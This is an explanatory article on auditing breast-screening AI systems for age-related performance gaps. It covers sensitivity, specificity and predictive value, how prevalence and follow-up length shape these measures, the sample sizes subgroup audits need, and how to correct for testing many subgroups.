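# Age-related performance gaps in mammography AI and what subgroup audits reveal

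## Screening mammography, AI scores and subgroup audits

Screening mammography uses X-rays to look for breast cancer in women who have no symptoms. It aims to find tumours early, when treatment is often simpler and more likely to work. Many countries run public screening programmes that invite every woman in a set age range. Specialists have traditionally read the images, but artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of that work in some clinics. The performance of these systems can vary with a woman's age, breast density and, in some studies, ethnicity. Researchers look for such differences with a subgroup audit, which reports a system's performance separately for defined groups of people or images.

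### Invitations, images and readers

Countries disagree about when screening should begin. England's National Health Service (NHS) invites women every three years, and its *Breast screening* overview gives the age range as 50 up to a woman's 71st birthday. *Age-specific differences in tumour characteristics* (Jonsson, Andersson and colleagues, 2024) describes a Swedish programme for women aged 40 to 74, which did not fully cover women in their forties until 2012. In *Breast Cancer* (2024), the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) recommends a mammogram every two years from 40 to 74. Its 2016 recommendation started routine screening at 50 and left screening in the forties to individual choice.

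Germany starts screening at 50, but on 15 October 2026 the committee that decides what statutory health insurance covers voted to lower the age to 45, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Mammografie-Screening künftig ab 45 Jahren Kassenleistung* (2026). If the health ministry does not object, the newly eligible women should be able to book from August 2027, and invitations are planned from January 2028. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* strongly recommend screening at 50 to 69, suggest it more cautiously at 45 to 49 and 70 to 74, and suggest against it at 40 to 44.

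A standard examination consists of two images of each breast, a craniocaudal view from above and a mediolateral oblique view from the side at an angle. In single reading, the usual practice in the United States, one specialist reads the images. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two specialists judge the images independently and any disagreement is then resolved. British centres call this step arbitration, and Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, describe two versions of it. One of the London centres in their study sends only disagreements to arbitration. The other sends every case that either reader wants to take further, even when both agree. In Germany, a suspicious reading by either reader leads to a consensus conference between the two readers and a head radiologist.

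If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman, meaning it calls her back for more tests. (Machine-learning papers often use "recall" to mean sensitivity, but in screening it only means calling a woman back.) The tests may include further mammograms, ultrasound and a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a small tissue sample for laboratory testing.

Few screened women are called back for more tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women through the German programme. Of every 1,000, about 118 went to a consensus conference, 42 were recalled for tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer. The NHS leaflet for women gives rounder numbers for England, where 4 of every 100 women screened need more tests and 1 of those 4 has cancer. Most recalled women therefore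 go through worry, and sometimes an invasive test, without having cancer.

Women can still be diagnosed with breast cancer after a clear result, because readers sometimes miss a tumour, some tumours do not show on a mammogram, and others grow after the appointment. An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed between a negative screen and the next scheduled screen.

### From four images to a flag

In the Google system that Warren and colleagues tested, one model uses all four images together to estimate how likely the examination is to contain cancer. A second model draws boxes around suspicious areas in each image. A third combines these boxes with features from the first model to score each box. The highest box score becomes the score for the whole examination.

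To act on a score, a clinic needs a threshold (some papers say "operating point"), the score above which the system flags an examination. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women, so the choice cannot be made on technical grounds alone. For the London study, the developer used 10,000 cases from each centre to choose that centre's threshold, and the researchers kept those women out of the test. The selection rules balanced missed cancers against false alarms and the number of arbitrations the flags would create. Each centre's threshold then applied to women of all ages.

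What happens after the AI flags a mammogram depends on the role the clinic gives the system. In the London study, the AI replaced the second reader, so each examination had one human and one AI result, and human arbitrators made the final decision. Clinics can also use AI for triage, where the score determines how much human attention an examination gets. AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI* describes an Italian plan of this kind, in which the AI result determines whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. The third role is decision support, where people read every examination and the software assists them.

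The system that Eisemann and colleagues studied, from the German company Vara, combines triage with decision support. It uses a separate model for each task, and both models output a score between 0 and 1. One tags about 60% of examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. The other provides a "safety net" for roughly the most suspicious 1.5%. It shows an alert only after the radiologist has judged one of these examinations unsuspicious, and the radiologist can reject the alert. The remaining examinations carry no AI mark.

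The consequences of an AI error differ between these roles. If the system replaces the second reader and misses a tumour, the first reader may still catch it. If a low score sends the examination to a single radiologist, the same error also means that no second radiologist reads it. The European Commission suggests AI support for double reading but suggests not replacing double reading with AI-supported single reading, and it rates the certainty of the evidence as very low in both cases. The Italian plan is in some tension with the second suggestion. Auditing the software alone and auditing the whole pathway can therefore give different answers for the same group of women.

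### The basic measures

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, an AI system scores all of them, and by the next scheduled screen 80 turn out to have had cancer. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Group | Women | With cancer | Cancers flagged | Cancer-free women flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 10,000 | 80 | 60 | 496 | 75% | 95.0% | 10.8% |
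| Under 50 | 2,000 | 10 | 4 | 140 | 40% | 93.0% | 2.8% |
| 50 and over | 8,000 | 70 | 56 | 356 | 80% | 95.5% | 13.6% |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the system flags. Across all women, it is 60 of 80, or 75%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the system does not flag. Across all women, it is 9,424 of 9,920, or 95%. The other 496 are false positives.

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged women who have cancer. The system flagged 556 women, of whom 60 had cancer, so its positive predictive value was 10.8%. This is low despite a specificity of 95% because cancer-free women outnumber women with cancer by 124 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

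The system missed 20 cancers. If no human reader recalled the women with these cancers, and doctors diagnosed the tumours before the next screen, they were interval cancers. An audit with no follow-up after the screen would leave them out and make the system look better than it was.

The table does not include the AUC (area under the curve), a common measure, because calculating it requires the individual scores. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer case scores higher than a randomly chosen cancer-free case. With 80 women with cancer and 9,920 without, there are 793,600 possible pairs, and an AUC of 0.90 would mean that the woman with cancer had the higher score in about 714,000 of them. The AUC is convenient for comparing systems because it does not depend on a threshold, but a clinic cannot work out from it how many cancers a system will miss at the threshold in use.

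### Why age matters

Breast cancer becomes more common with age. The USPSTF puts the peak in the United States at ages 70 to 74, with 468 cases per 100,000 women. The same number of screening examinations therefore includes fewer cancers in younger women than in older women, which leaves fewer cases for testing whether a system detects them.

Breast density usually moves the other way. Density is the amount of glandular and fibrous tissue on a mammogram, and radiologists commonly grade it on a scale from A to D:

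- A: almost entirely fatty
- B: scattered areas of dense tissue
- C: heterogeneously dense
- D: extremely dense

Most studies group density categories C and D together as "dense". Dense tissue can hide tumours because both look white on an X-ray. The USPSTF notes that dense breasts lower both the sensitivity and the specificity of mammography and are associated with a higher risk of cancer.

The share of women with dense breasts can fall steeply with age. In rural China, *Breast cancer risk factors and mammographic density among 12518 average-risk women* (2023) found dense breasts in 84% of women aged 45 to 49 and in 34% of those aged 60 to 64. *Assessment of the Breast Density Prevalence in Swiss Women* (2024) found the same trend, with grades C and D predominating in the younger groups and A and B more common from 65. The share also varies a good deal between populations. In *Distribution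 of dense breasts using screening mammography in Korean women*, Bae, Shin and colleagues (2014) classed 78% of 231,058 women as dense, against 34% in the German study. The Korean figure covers women from the age of 30 and the German one only those from 50 to 69, so age explains some of the difference. Radiologists also differ in how they grade the same breast.

Tumours also differ by age. Mesa-Eguiagaray, Wild and colleagues (2025), in *Breast cancer-specific survival by molecular subtype in different age groups of women*, analysed 71,784 invasive cancers in Scotland. Grade III tumours, whose cells look least like normal tissue, made up 46% of cases under 50, 32% at 50 to 69 and 26% from 70. The drop from 32% to 26% is probably an artefact of missing data, since the registry has no grade for 30% of the oldest women. Among tumours of known grade, the shares were 52%, 35% and 36%. Screening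 may also explain part of the drop at age 50, because it tends to find less aggressive tumours and Scotland does not routinely screen younger women.

Sweden allows a fairer comparison because it invites women from 40. In Jonsson and colleagues' data, the high-grade share of graded invasive cancers fell steadily from 33% at ages 40 to 49 to 21% at 70 to 74, a smaller difference than in Scotland. Over the same ages, the share of screen-detected cancers that were ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct) fell from 20% to 11%. Screening found 47% of invasive cancers in the youngest group and 69% in the oldest. The rest included both interval cancers and cancers in women who had not attended screening. Even so, a test set of only screen-detected cancers will probably leave out more of the difficult cases among younger women.

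Age is also related to screening history. The youngest women in a screening programme are mostly attending for the first time, so a reader has no earlier images to compare. In the German control group, where radiologists worked without AI, the estimated recall rate was 96.5 per 1,000 at a first screen and 25.7 at later ones. Vara's system uses earlier images when they exist, while Google's does not analyse them. A difference between age groups could therefore be partly due to differences between first and later visits.

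The London study covered women aged 50 to 70 and the German one women aged 50 to 69, so despite their size, neither provides evidence about women of 45. English archives may include some women aged 47 to 49, because the AgeX trial studied an extra screen at those ages, but Swedish and American data are a more natural place to look. The gap is pressing in Germany, where women aged 45 to 49 are due to start entering the screening programme in 2027. Vara's thresholds came from data representative of German screening, which has so far begun at 50.

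### What a subgroup audit adds

An overall sensitivity is an average of the sensitivities in each group, weighted by each group's share of the cancers. Women under 50 have 10 of the 80 cancers in the invented programme, so the sum is

(10/80 × 40%) + (70/80 × 80%) = 75%.

The younger women have one eighth of the cancers, so their group's sensitivity has a weight of one eighth in the overall figure. If the system had missed all their cancers, overall sensitivity would have dropped only from 75% to 70%, and a buyer who saw only that figure might not have noticed a problem. Overall specificity is also a weighted average, but each group's weight is its share of the women without cancer.

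An audit reports results for each age group separately. A performance gap is a difference between groups in a stated measure, and the measure needs to be named every time. Here the gap is 40 percentage points in sensitivity and 2.5 percentage points in specificity. Positive predictive value also differs, but some of that gap would exist even if the system worked equally well at all ages, because a smaller share of the younger women have cancer.

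Subgroup audits can also compare results by equipment. Warren and colleagues broke their results down by age, ethnicity, breast density, local deprivation, first or later screen, and manufacturer of the X-ray machine. The manufacturer matters because a system can do well on average even if its training data included very few images of one kind. Siemens machines produced only 0.9% of the images in this system's training data, but they make up 16% of the machines in the NHS programme.

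Splitting the data makes each estimate less precise. With 10 cancers in the younger group, a single woman changes the sensitivity by 10 percentage points, and a figure of 40% could easily be due to chance. Real audits also face this problem. Warren and colleagues began with 50,000 women and, after exclusions, had 723 with cancer, under a definition that extended to the next screening round. Of their 29 subgroups, 25 had fewer than 300 cancers, and they had too few cancers to divide the ethnic groups more finely.

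## Choosing the measure and the reference standard

Two auditors can reach opposite conclusions about age from the same AI scores for the same women if only one of them uses a measure that depends on how common cancer is in each age group. They may also count different women as having cancer if they follow them for different lengths of time.

### How prevalence changes the measures

Suppose an AI system works equally well in two age groups. In both, it flags 80% of the women with cancer and 7% of the women without it. The groups differ only in prevalence, the share of women who have cancer, which is 2 per 1,000 in the younger group and 10 per 1,000 in the older one. The table shows the results for 10,000 women in each group.

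| | Younger women | Older women |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 20 | 100 |
| Cancers flagged | 16 | 80 |
| Cancer-free women flagged | 699 | 693 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 93% | 93% |
| Positive predictive value | 2.2% | 10.3% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 1.6 | 8.0 |

The number of false positives is almost the same, but the older group has five times as many cancers to set against them. In general:

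Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

An auditor who compared only positive predictive values would report a large age gap in a system that reads both groups equally well. Positive predictive value still matters for deciding whom to screen, since the system flags about 44 healthy women for each cancer it finds in the younger group and about 9 in the older group. But it is a poor target for the developer. To bring the younger group up to 10.3%, the system would have to cut its false positives there from 699 to about 139 without missing any of the cancers it now finds, and in practice a higher threshold would miss some.

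Detection rates also depend on prevalence, so they can hide a gap in sensitivity as well as create the appearance of one. If the system's sensitivity in older women fell to 40%, it would still detect 4 cancers per 1,000 older women, compared with 1.6 per 1,000 younger women.

Human readers in New South Wales, Australia, show the same effect on a smaller scale. Mistry, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Breast Density on Screening Performance*, analysed 564,681 women in the state's screening programme. Among returning women with density B, positive predictive value was 16.0% at ages 50 to 59 and 28.4% at 70 to 74, while specificity was almost the same (97.4% and 97.5%). Sensitivity rose from 81% to 87%, and cancers from 6.0 to 11.0 per 1,000. If only the cancer rate had changed, positive predictive value would have reached about 26%, so prevalence explains most of the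 difference.

Test sets with added cancers distort positive predictive value much further. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial system on 1,200 breasts, 27% of which had cancer. The system flagged 282 of the 318 breasts with cancer and 111 of the 882 without, which gives a positive predictive value of 72%. With 8 cancers per 1,000 breasts, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 5%.

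### Thresholds and false positives

The AUC does not depend on prevalence, but an AUC calculated for one age group compares women only with others in that group. If younger women's scores were all 0.2 lower than those of older women with equally suspicious mammograms, the AUC would be identical in both groups because the ranking within each group would be the same. But a single threshold for all ages would miss more of the younger women's cancers.

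Researchers ran Google's system silently alongside routine screening in London. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.98 per breast in both the archived and the new mammograms. But with a threshold chosen on older data, the system at first flagged 11.3% of women at one centre and 12.3% at the other, and the researchers had to change the threshold. Public Health England's *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* treats results at clinically relevant thresholds as more useful than the AUC.

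At a fixed threshold, an audit needs a measure for each kind of error. The false-positive rate, which is 100% minus specificity, doesn't measure missed cancers, so a system that never flagged anyone would have a perfect score. But it makes differences in false alarms easier to see than specificity does. *Breast density effect on the sensitivity of digital screening mammography* (Payne, Hickman and colleagues, 2024) studied human reading at one British site. Specificity was 95.7% in women aged 50 to 60 and 97.1% in those aged 61 to 70, a difference of 1.4 percentage points. That difference meant nearly 50% more false positives per 1,000 women in the younger group than in the older one (42.5 compared with 28.9).

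Even sensitivity and specificity are equal across groups only under certain conditions. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, used causal diagrams to work out which measures should stay the same when groups differ. If only prevalence differs, as in the invented table, a model that uses only the image will have the same sensitivity and specificity in every group. If the disease also looks different between groups, even the best possible model will generally perform unequally. Younger women tend to have denser breasts and different tumours, so an age gap in sensitivity does not by itself prove that the system is badly built.

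### Who counts as having had cancer

Sensitivity also depends on the reference standard, the rule for who counts as having had cancer. No programme can biopsy every woman it screens, so researchers use the diagnoses that doctors make at screening or within a set period afterwards.

The length of that period can change the result enormously. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, used VAI.B, a Swedish collection of screening mammograms linked to the national breast cancer register. They calculated the radiologists' sensitivity for four lengths of follow-up, at a specificity of 93%:

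| Follow-up after the mammogram | Radiologists' sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 93% |
| 24 months | 73% |
| 36 months | 54% |
| 48 months | 33% |

With longer follow-up, more of the examinations that the radiologists had passed as normal counted as missed cancers, though the readings themselves had not changed. Swedish women in these data typically returned after two years, so a 36-month period also includes many cancers that readers found at the next screen.

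The figures for Google's system show where such a drop comes from. Its sensitivity was 0.913 when Kelly and colleagues counted only cancers found at the screen itself, and 0.541 with 39 months of follow-up. The longer period covered 2,001 cancers:

- 876 found at the original screen, of which the AI flagged about 800
- 336 interval cancers, of which it flagged 84
- 789 found at the next screen, of which it flagged about 198

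That makes about 1,082 of 2,001, or 54%. Someone who saw the two sensitivities in separate brochures could easily think one belonged to a good product and the other to a bad one.

Short follow-up also favours radiologists over AI. A woman has a biopsy at screening only if human readers recall her, so nobody investigates when the AI flags a woman whom the readers passed. If she has cancer, the flag counts as correct only if doctors diagnose the cancer before follow-up ends. Otherwise, it counts as a false positive. The *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* calls this differential verification and says that it biases most retrospective studies.

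A Danish study shows the bias. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial AI system on 257,671 mammograms. The AI figures below use a threshold at which the system had the same specificity as the average first reader.

| Cancers counted | Number | Double reading | First reader | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
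| Found at screening | 1,479 | 100% | 85.3% | 73.6% |
| Interval cancers | 562 | 5.3% | 6.9% | 19.4% |
| Both | 2,041 | 73.9% | 63.7% | 58.6% |

Double reading scores 100% in the top row because that row contains only the cancers it found. The AI did worse than the first reader on those cancers and better on interval cancers. When Elhakim and colleagues also counted cancers from the next screen and later years, the AI's overall sensitivity was higher than the first reader's.

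Schurz and colleagues argue that follow-up should last at least 36 months, partly because the three AI systems they tested performed about as well as radiologists with follow-up of that length. This is weak evidence on its own, since AI and radiologists may not be equally good. The way cancers enter the records is a better reason to distrust short follow-up.

### How the reference standard can hide an age gap

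Leaving out interval cancers raises measured sensitivity more in younger women than in older women. In the British data of Payne and colleagues, interval cancers made up 128 of 331 cancers (39%) in women up to 60 and 77 of 283 (27%) in older women. When these are counted, the human readers' sensitivity is 61.3% in the younger group and 72.8% in the older. Without them, it would be 100% in both groups, hiding the gap of 11.5 percentage points.

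The same thing can happen to an AI system. Suppose it flagged 90% of screen-detected cancers and 25% of interval cancers at every age. On these British cancers, its sensitivity would be 65% in the younger group and 72% in the older. An audit of screen-detected cancers alone would show 90% sensitivity in both groups.

The share of cancers that are interval cancers varies even more with density. In New South Wales, Mistry and colleagues found that interval cancers made up about 11% of all cancers in women with density A and about 47% in women with density D. A test set limited to screen-detected cancers therefore leaves out nearly half the cancers in the group where mammography works worst.

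Follow-up should at least cover the time between screens. Half of the British interval cancers were found more than 24 months after the mammogram, so a two-year follow-up that suits Denmark would miss them in the United Kingdom, where women are screened every three years. The systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* covers six studies that report error rates or sensitivity and specificity. Two counted only screen-detected cancers, and four added interval cancers over 12 or 24 months. These differences make it risky to compare age gaps between studies.

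Longer follow-up also counts cancers that nobody could have seen at screening. In the Norwegian review *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 interval cancers. They judged that readers had missed 8, and they found no sign of cancer in 19 even with hindsight. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, report no visible abnormality in 82 of 119 Swiss cases. Fast-growing tumours are the least likely to have been visible at screening. If they are more common in younger women, as the higher tumour grades at those ages suggest, long follow-up will widen the age gap even without reading errors.

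An audit that counts women rather than lesions can also credit the AI with finding a cancer when it marked the wrong place. In the Norwegian review, the system marked the right place in 16 of the 46 cases and the wrong place in 11. Google's system marked the exact lesion in 58% of the women it flagged who later had an interval cancer. Counting by lesion instead of by breast made only a modest difference in the test set that Taib and colleagues used, where the AI's AUC fell from 0.942 to 0.929. Human readers' AUC fell more, from 0.878 to 0.851. But most cancers in that set were visible on a mammogram, and the difference may be larger for interval cancers.

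No single follow-up length solves all of these problems, so a sensible audit reports screen-detected, interval and next-round cancers separately for each age group. Readers can then see which kind of cancer produces a gap.

An audit should also check that the rule works the same way at every age. In the Google study, most women needed a later screen to count as cancer-free, but women aged 68 and over did not, because they were leaving the screening programme. Few of them could therefore have had a cancer detected at the next round. Because the AI found only a quarter of such cancers, its sensitivity probably looks better in the oldest women than it would under a uniform rule.

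### Comparing age groups and comparing readers

An auditor can ask whether the AI does worse in younger women than in older women, or whether it does worse than human readers on the younger women's mammograms. The answer can be yes to one question and no to the other.

Human readers at the British site had sensitivities of roughly 61% in the younger group and 73% in the older. An AI system with sensitivities of 61% and 83% would be at least as good as the readers in both groups, but the age gap would grow from 12 to 22 percentage points. A system with sensitivities of 60% and 61% would have almost no age gap, but it would miss 12 more of every 100 cancers in older women than the readers did.

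The argument for comparing age groups is that women and programmes need to know how far they can trust a clear result. Low sensitivity in one group may justify an ultrasound scan or a different threshold, whether or not human readers do better. Comparing the AI only with humans would also make existing inequalities the standard for new technology. But younger women's mammograms are often harder to read, so a gap between age groups does not show that the AI has a particular defect, or that closing the gap would help anyone.

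The argument for comparing the AI with readers, rather than comparing its performance across age groups, is that a programme usually has to decide who or what reads its younger women's mammograms. The AI and the readers also read the same images, so density, tumour type and screening history are the same for both.

An audit's result depends on which human readers the AI is compared with. Public Health England recommends double reading plus arbitration as the comparator. Kelly and colleagues chose the first reader, as the fairest match for a typical human, and set a non-inferiority margin (the largest loss of performance, fixed in advance, that a study will accept as "no worse") of 5 percentage points. In Denmark, double reading was about 10 percentage points more sensitive than the first reader, so a system could match the first reader and still be inferior to double reading. Kelly and colleagues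 found no notable differences across subgroups in how the AI compared with the first reader, but this does not mean that the AI was equally sensitive at all ages.

When an AI system replaces a reader, comparing it with human readers should probably take priority. This is harder when a programme extends screening to new ages, as Germany is doing, because it has no routine readings of women at those ages. Comparing the system's results across age groups in data from other countries may then give the best available warning of poor performance at the new ages.

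### Choosing age bands

Researchers group women by age in different ways. Schurz and colleagues used 40–49, 50–69 and 70–74, with a separate split at 55 as a rough marker of menopause. Payne and colleagues split the women at 60, and Mistry and colleagues used 50–59, 60–69 and 70–74. "Younger women" therefore means women in their forties in one study and in their fifties in another.

Age bands are most useful when their edges match a decision, such as the age at which invitations start, but wide bands can still hide differences. In New South Wales, cancers rose from 7.1 per 1,000 women in their fifties to 9.1 in their sixties, and a 50–69 band would merge the two. Narrow bands contain few cancers. A full year of screening in VAI.B, about 41,000 examinations, included only 147 with cancer at ages 40 to 49, even with three years of follow-up. Fitting a smooth curve, as Mistry and colleagues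 did for density, avoids sharp cutoffs but still needs enough cases across its range.

Age bands also reflect screening history. In the British data, 93% of first screens were in the younger band. Readers recalled 5.0% of younger women and 4.0% of older women overall. Among returning women, they recalled 4.4% and 3.9%, so excluding first screens removes about half of the age gap in recall rates.

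### Decisions to fix before seeing the results

An auditor who looks at the results before choosing among the many defensible options can find one that shows a gap, or one that does not. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) demonstrated this with a model that predicts public health insurance coverage. Changing only the evaluation method produced very different fairness scores, so a dishonest developer could present a discriminating model as fair. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) also found that conclusions changed with the metric, the threshold and the definition of the groups.

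An audit plan should therefore settle these points in writing before anyone sees results by age:

- whether the main comparison is between age groups or with human readers, and if with readers, whether that means the first reader or double reading with arbitration
- the main measures, normally sensitivity and the false-positive rate at the threshold the clinic will use
- how long follow-up lasts, and whether next-round cancers count
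- whether a correct flag means the right woman, the right breast or the right lesion
- what happens to women without follow-up, since excluding them can remove those who find it hardest to attend
- the age bands, and whether to report first and later screens separately
- the smallest gap that would change the decision to use the system, which also determines how many cancers the audit needs

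## How many cancers a subgroup audit needs

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose mammograms the AI flags, so mammograms from healthy women add nothing to the estimate. An audit can include tens of thousands of mammograms from women under 50 and still have fewer than 200 cancers to estimate it from. Once an auditor has chosen the smallest gap that matters, they need to know how many cancers it takes to detect that gap and how many women a programme must screen to find them.

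### The precision of one sensitivity figure

If a system flags a share p of n cancers, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically lies from the true value by chance. If many auditors each drew their own sample of women and calculated the interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity.

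In *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model*, Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025) tested a system from the Korean company Lunit on screening examinations from four US hospitals in the Emory network. Tomosynthesis is a form of mammography that builds a stack of thin image slices from several X-ray angles. The system flagged 73% of the 1,368 cancers found at screening. The table applies the formula to several groups, using 73% throughout so that only the number of cancers changes.

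| Group | Examinations | Cancers | 95% interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 163,449 | 1,368 | ±2 |
| Aged 50 to 75 | 110,697 | 998 | ±3 |
| Under 50 | 38,073 | 182 | ±6 |
| Density D | 9,041 | 51 | ±12 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 4,799 | 27 | ±17 |

Specificity is much easier to estimate precisely. With almost 38,000 cancer-free examinations in women under 50, the interval around a specificity of 95% is ±0.2 percentage points.

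The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of cancers, so halving it takes four times as many. At a sensitivity of 73%, an interval of ±5 points needs 303 cancers and one of ±2.5 points needs about 1,200. Women under 50 in the Emory data had 4.8 cancers per 1,000 examinations, so even an interval of ±5 points would take about 63,000 examinations in that age group.

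The reference standard also affects how many cancers an audit needs. An interval of ±5 points requires the most cancers when sensitivity is 50%, at 385, compared with 139 when sensitivity is 90%. Long follow-up lowers measured sensitivity towards 50%, which raises the number needed, although it also supplies more cancers.

The formula is unreliable in small groups. In simulations for *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), intervals of this type missed the true value too often in small groups and came close to their nominal 95% coverage only once a group had about 100 members. If a system flags 10 out of 10 cancers, the formula fails completely and gives an interval of 100% ± 0. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 72% to 100% for the same data.

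### Comparing two groups

Suppose the true sensitivity is 75% in older women and 65% in younger women, and an audit has n cancers in each group. Both estimates vary by chance, so the standard error of the gap combines the two:

√[(0.75 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ n] = √(0.415 ÷ n)

A conventional test at the 5% level declares a gap significant if the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall short about half the time, and the audit's power, its probability of detecting the gap, would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true gap must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. This gives

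0.10 = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.415 ÷ n)

n = 2.80² × 0.415 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 326

A slightly more exact version of the calculation gives 329, so the audit needs about 330 cancers in each group. At 5 cancers per 1,000 screens, that means some 65,000 screens per group. The requirement rises steeply as the gap shrinks:

| True sensitivities | Cancers per group | Screens per group |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 55% | 85 | 17,000 |
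| 75% and 60% | 150 | 30,000 |
| 75% and 65% | 330 | 65,000 |
| 75% and 70% | 1,250 | 250,000 |

Real groups are rarely the same size, and the size of the smaller one limits how small a gap an audit can detect. With 182 cancers in women under 50 and 998 in women aged 50 to 75, the Emory data have 80% power to detect a gap of about 10 points. Adding unlimited older women would only lower that to 9 points. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, make the same point about audits of clinical risk models in general. They tested an audit procedure on synthetic patients grouped in 15 ways, such as by income or insurance. The size of the gap in each grouping correlated only moderately (0.56) with how often that grouping produced significant results. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap the data could reliably detect.

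Published audits often fall short of these numbers. In the London study by Warren and colleagues, 11 of 14 subgroups defined by the tumour had fewer than 300 cancers, as did the 25 of 29 subgroups of women mentioned earlier. If the study's 723 cancers had fallen equally into the four age bands, each band would have had about 180, enough to detect a gap of about 15 points between two bands at a sensitivity near 50%. Warren and colleagues describe the subgroup results as exploratory for this reason. The problem also occurs outside mammography. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, only 57 of 156 clinical subgroups had enough patients to compare two types of model.

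### Reading an inconclusive result

A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that a system works equally well in both groups, although people often read it that way. In the Emory study, sensitivity was 71% in women under 50 and 72% in women aged 50 to 75. The difference was far from significant, but its 95% confidence interval ran from about 8 points worse for the younger women to 6 points better. The data therefore cannot rule out an 8-point deficit, which would mean 8 more missed cancers in every 100 among the younger women.

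Roy and colleagues list three explanations for an audit that finds no gap. There may be no gap, the auditor may have examined the wrong features, or the group may have been too small. The reported result looks the same in all three cases. Reporting a confidence interval and the smallest gap the audit could have detected at least lets a reader judge whether the group was too small.

Two groups' confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant. The Emory system's sensitivity was 71% in Black women (interval 67% to 74%) and 77% in white women (73% to 80%). These intervals overlap slightly, and Brown-Mulry and colleagues report no statistically significant difference in performance by race. But the interval for the difference in sensitivity, calculated from the rounded figures, runs from about 1 to 11 points, which excludes zero. Their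 statement may refer to the AUC, which was almost the same in both groups (0.91 and 0.92). Chance is still a plausible explanation for the gap in sensitivity, since the study compared many groups.

Even a statistically significant gap needs caution when the audit is small. With 50 cancers in each group and a true gap of 10 percentage points, an audit has about a one in five chance of finding a significant gap. The observed gap must reach about 18 points to be significant, so any audit that detects the gap will report it as nearly twice its real size or more. A larger follow-up study will usually find a smaller gap, and people may wrongly conclude that the developer has improved the system.

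Failing a non-inferiority test does not necessarily mean that an AI system is worse than human readers. The system passes if the whole interval for its difference from human readers lies above the margin, which was −5 points in the study by Kelly and colleagues. If the whole interval lies below −5, the system is worse by more than the margin allows. If the interval includes −5, the system fails the test, but the study has not shown whether it is worse by more than 5 points.

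In Kelly and colleagues' study, the AI was 7 points more sensitive than the first human reader among women from the most deprived tenth of areas in England. It still failed the test because the interval around that difference ran from −10 to +24 points. The group had 2,192 women, so at the study's average rate it would have included only about 38 cancers. A headline that the AI "failed in the most deprived areas" would report the test result correctly but badly mislead readers about the evidence. Kelly and colleagues found no similar pattern in neighbouring deprivation groups and attribute the result to chance.

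The AI also failed the test among women of mixed ethnicity, where its sensitivity was 4.8 points lower than the first reader's. That group had 21 cancers, so 4.8 points corresponds to one woman. The interval ran from −16 to 0. Kelly and colleagues calculated intervals for such small groups by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing cases. If the only disagreement in the data goes against the AI, none of these samples can favour it, so the interval cannot extend above 0.

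Some uncertain results are worth following up. Warren and colleagues found that replacing the second reader with AI lowered sensitivity by 5.7 points on images from Siemens machines (interval −14.3 to 0), a net difference of two cancers out of 35. The system was trained on few Siemens images, so there was reason to expect lower sensitivity before anyone saw the result. The gap is therefore a better candidate for a larger test than an equally uncertain one with no explanation.

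### Testing many groups

Suppose a system works equally well in all 29 subgroups, and an auditor runs one independent test at the 5% level in each. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁹ = 77%

On average, the auditor will find 1.45 statistically significant gaps that do not exist. This average holds whether or not the tests are independent. The 77% chance of finding at least one is only approximate, because the same woman is counted in separate subgroups for age, breast density and ethnicity.

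The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 29 tests, the threshold falls to 0.17%, and detecting a gap between 75% and 65% with 80% power takes about 660 cancers per group instead of 330. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Roy and colleagues used, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an audit declares significant.

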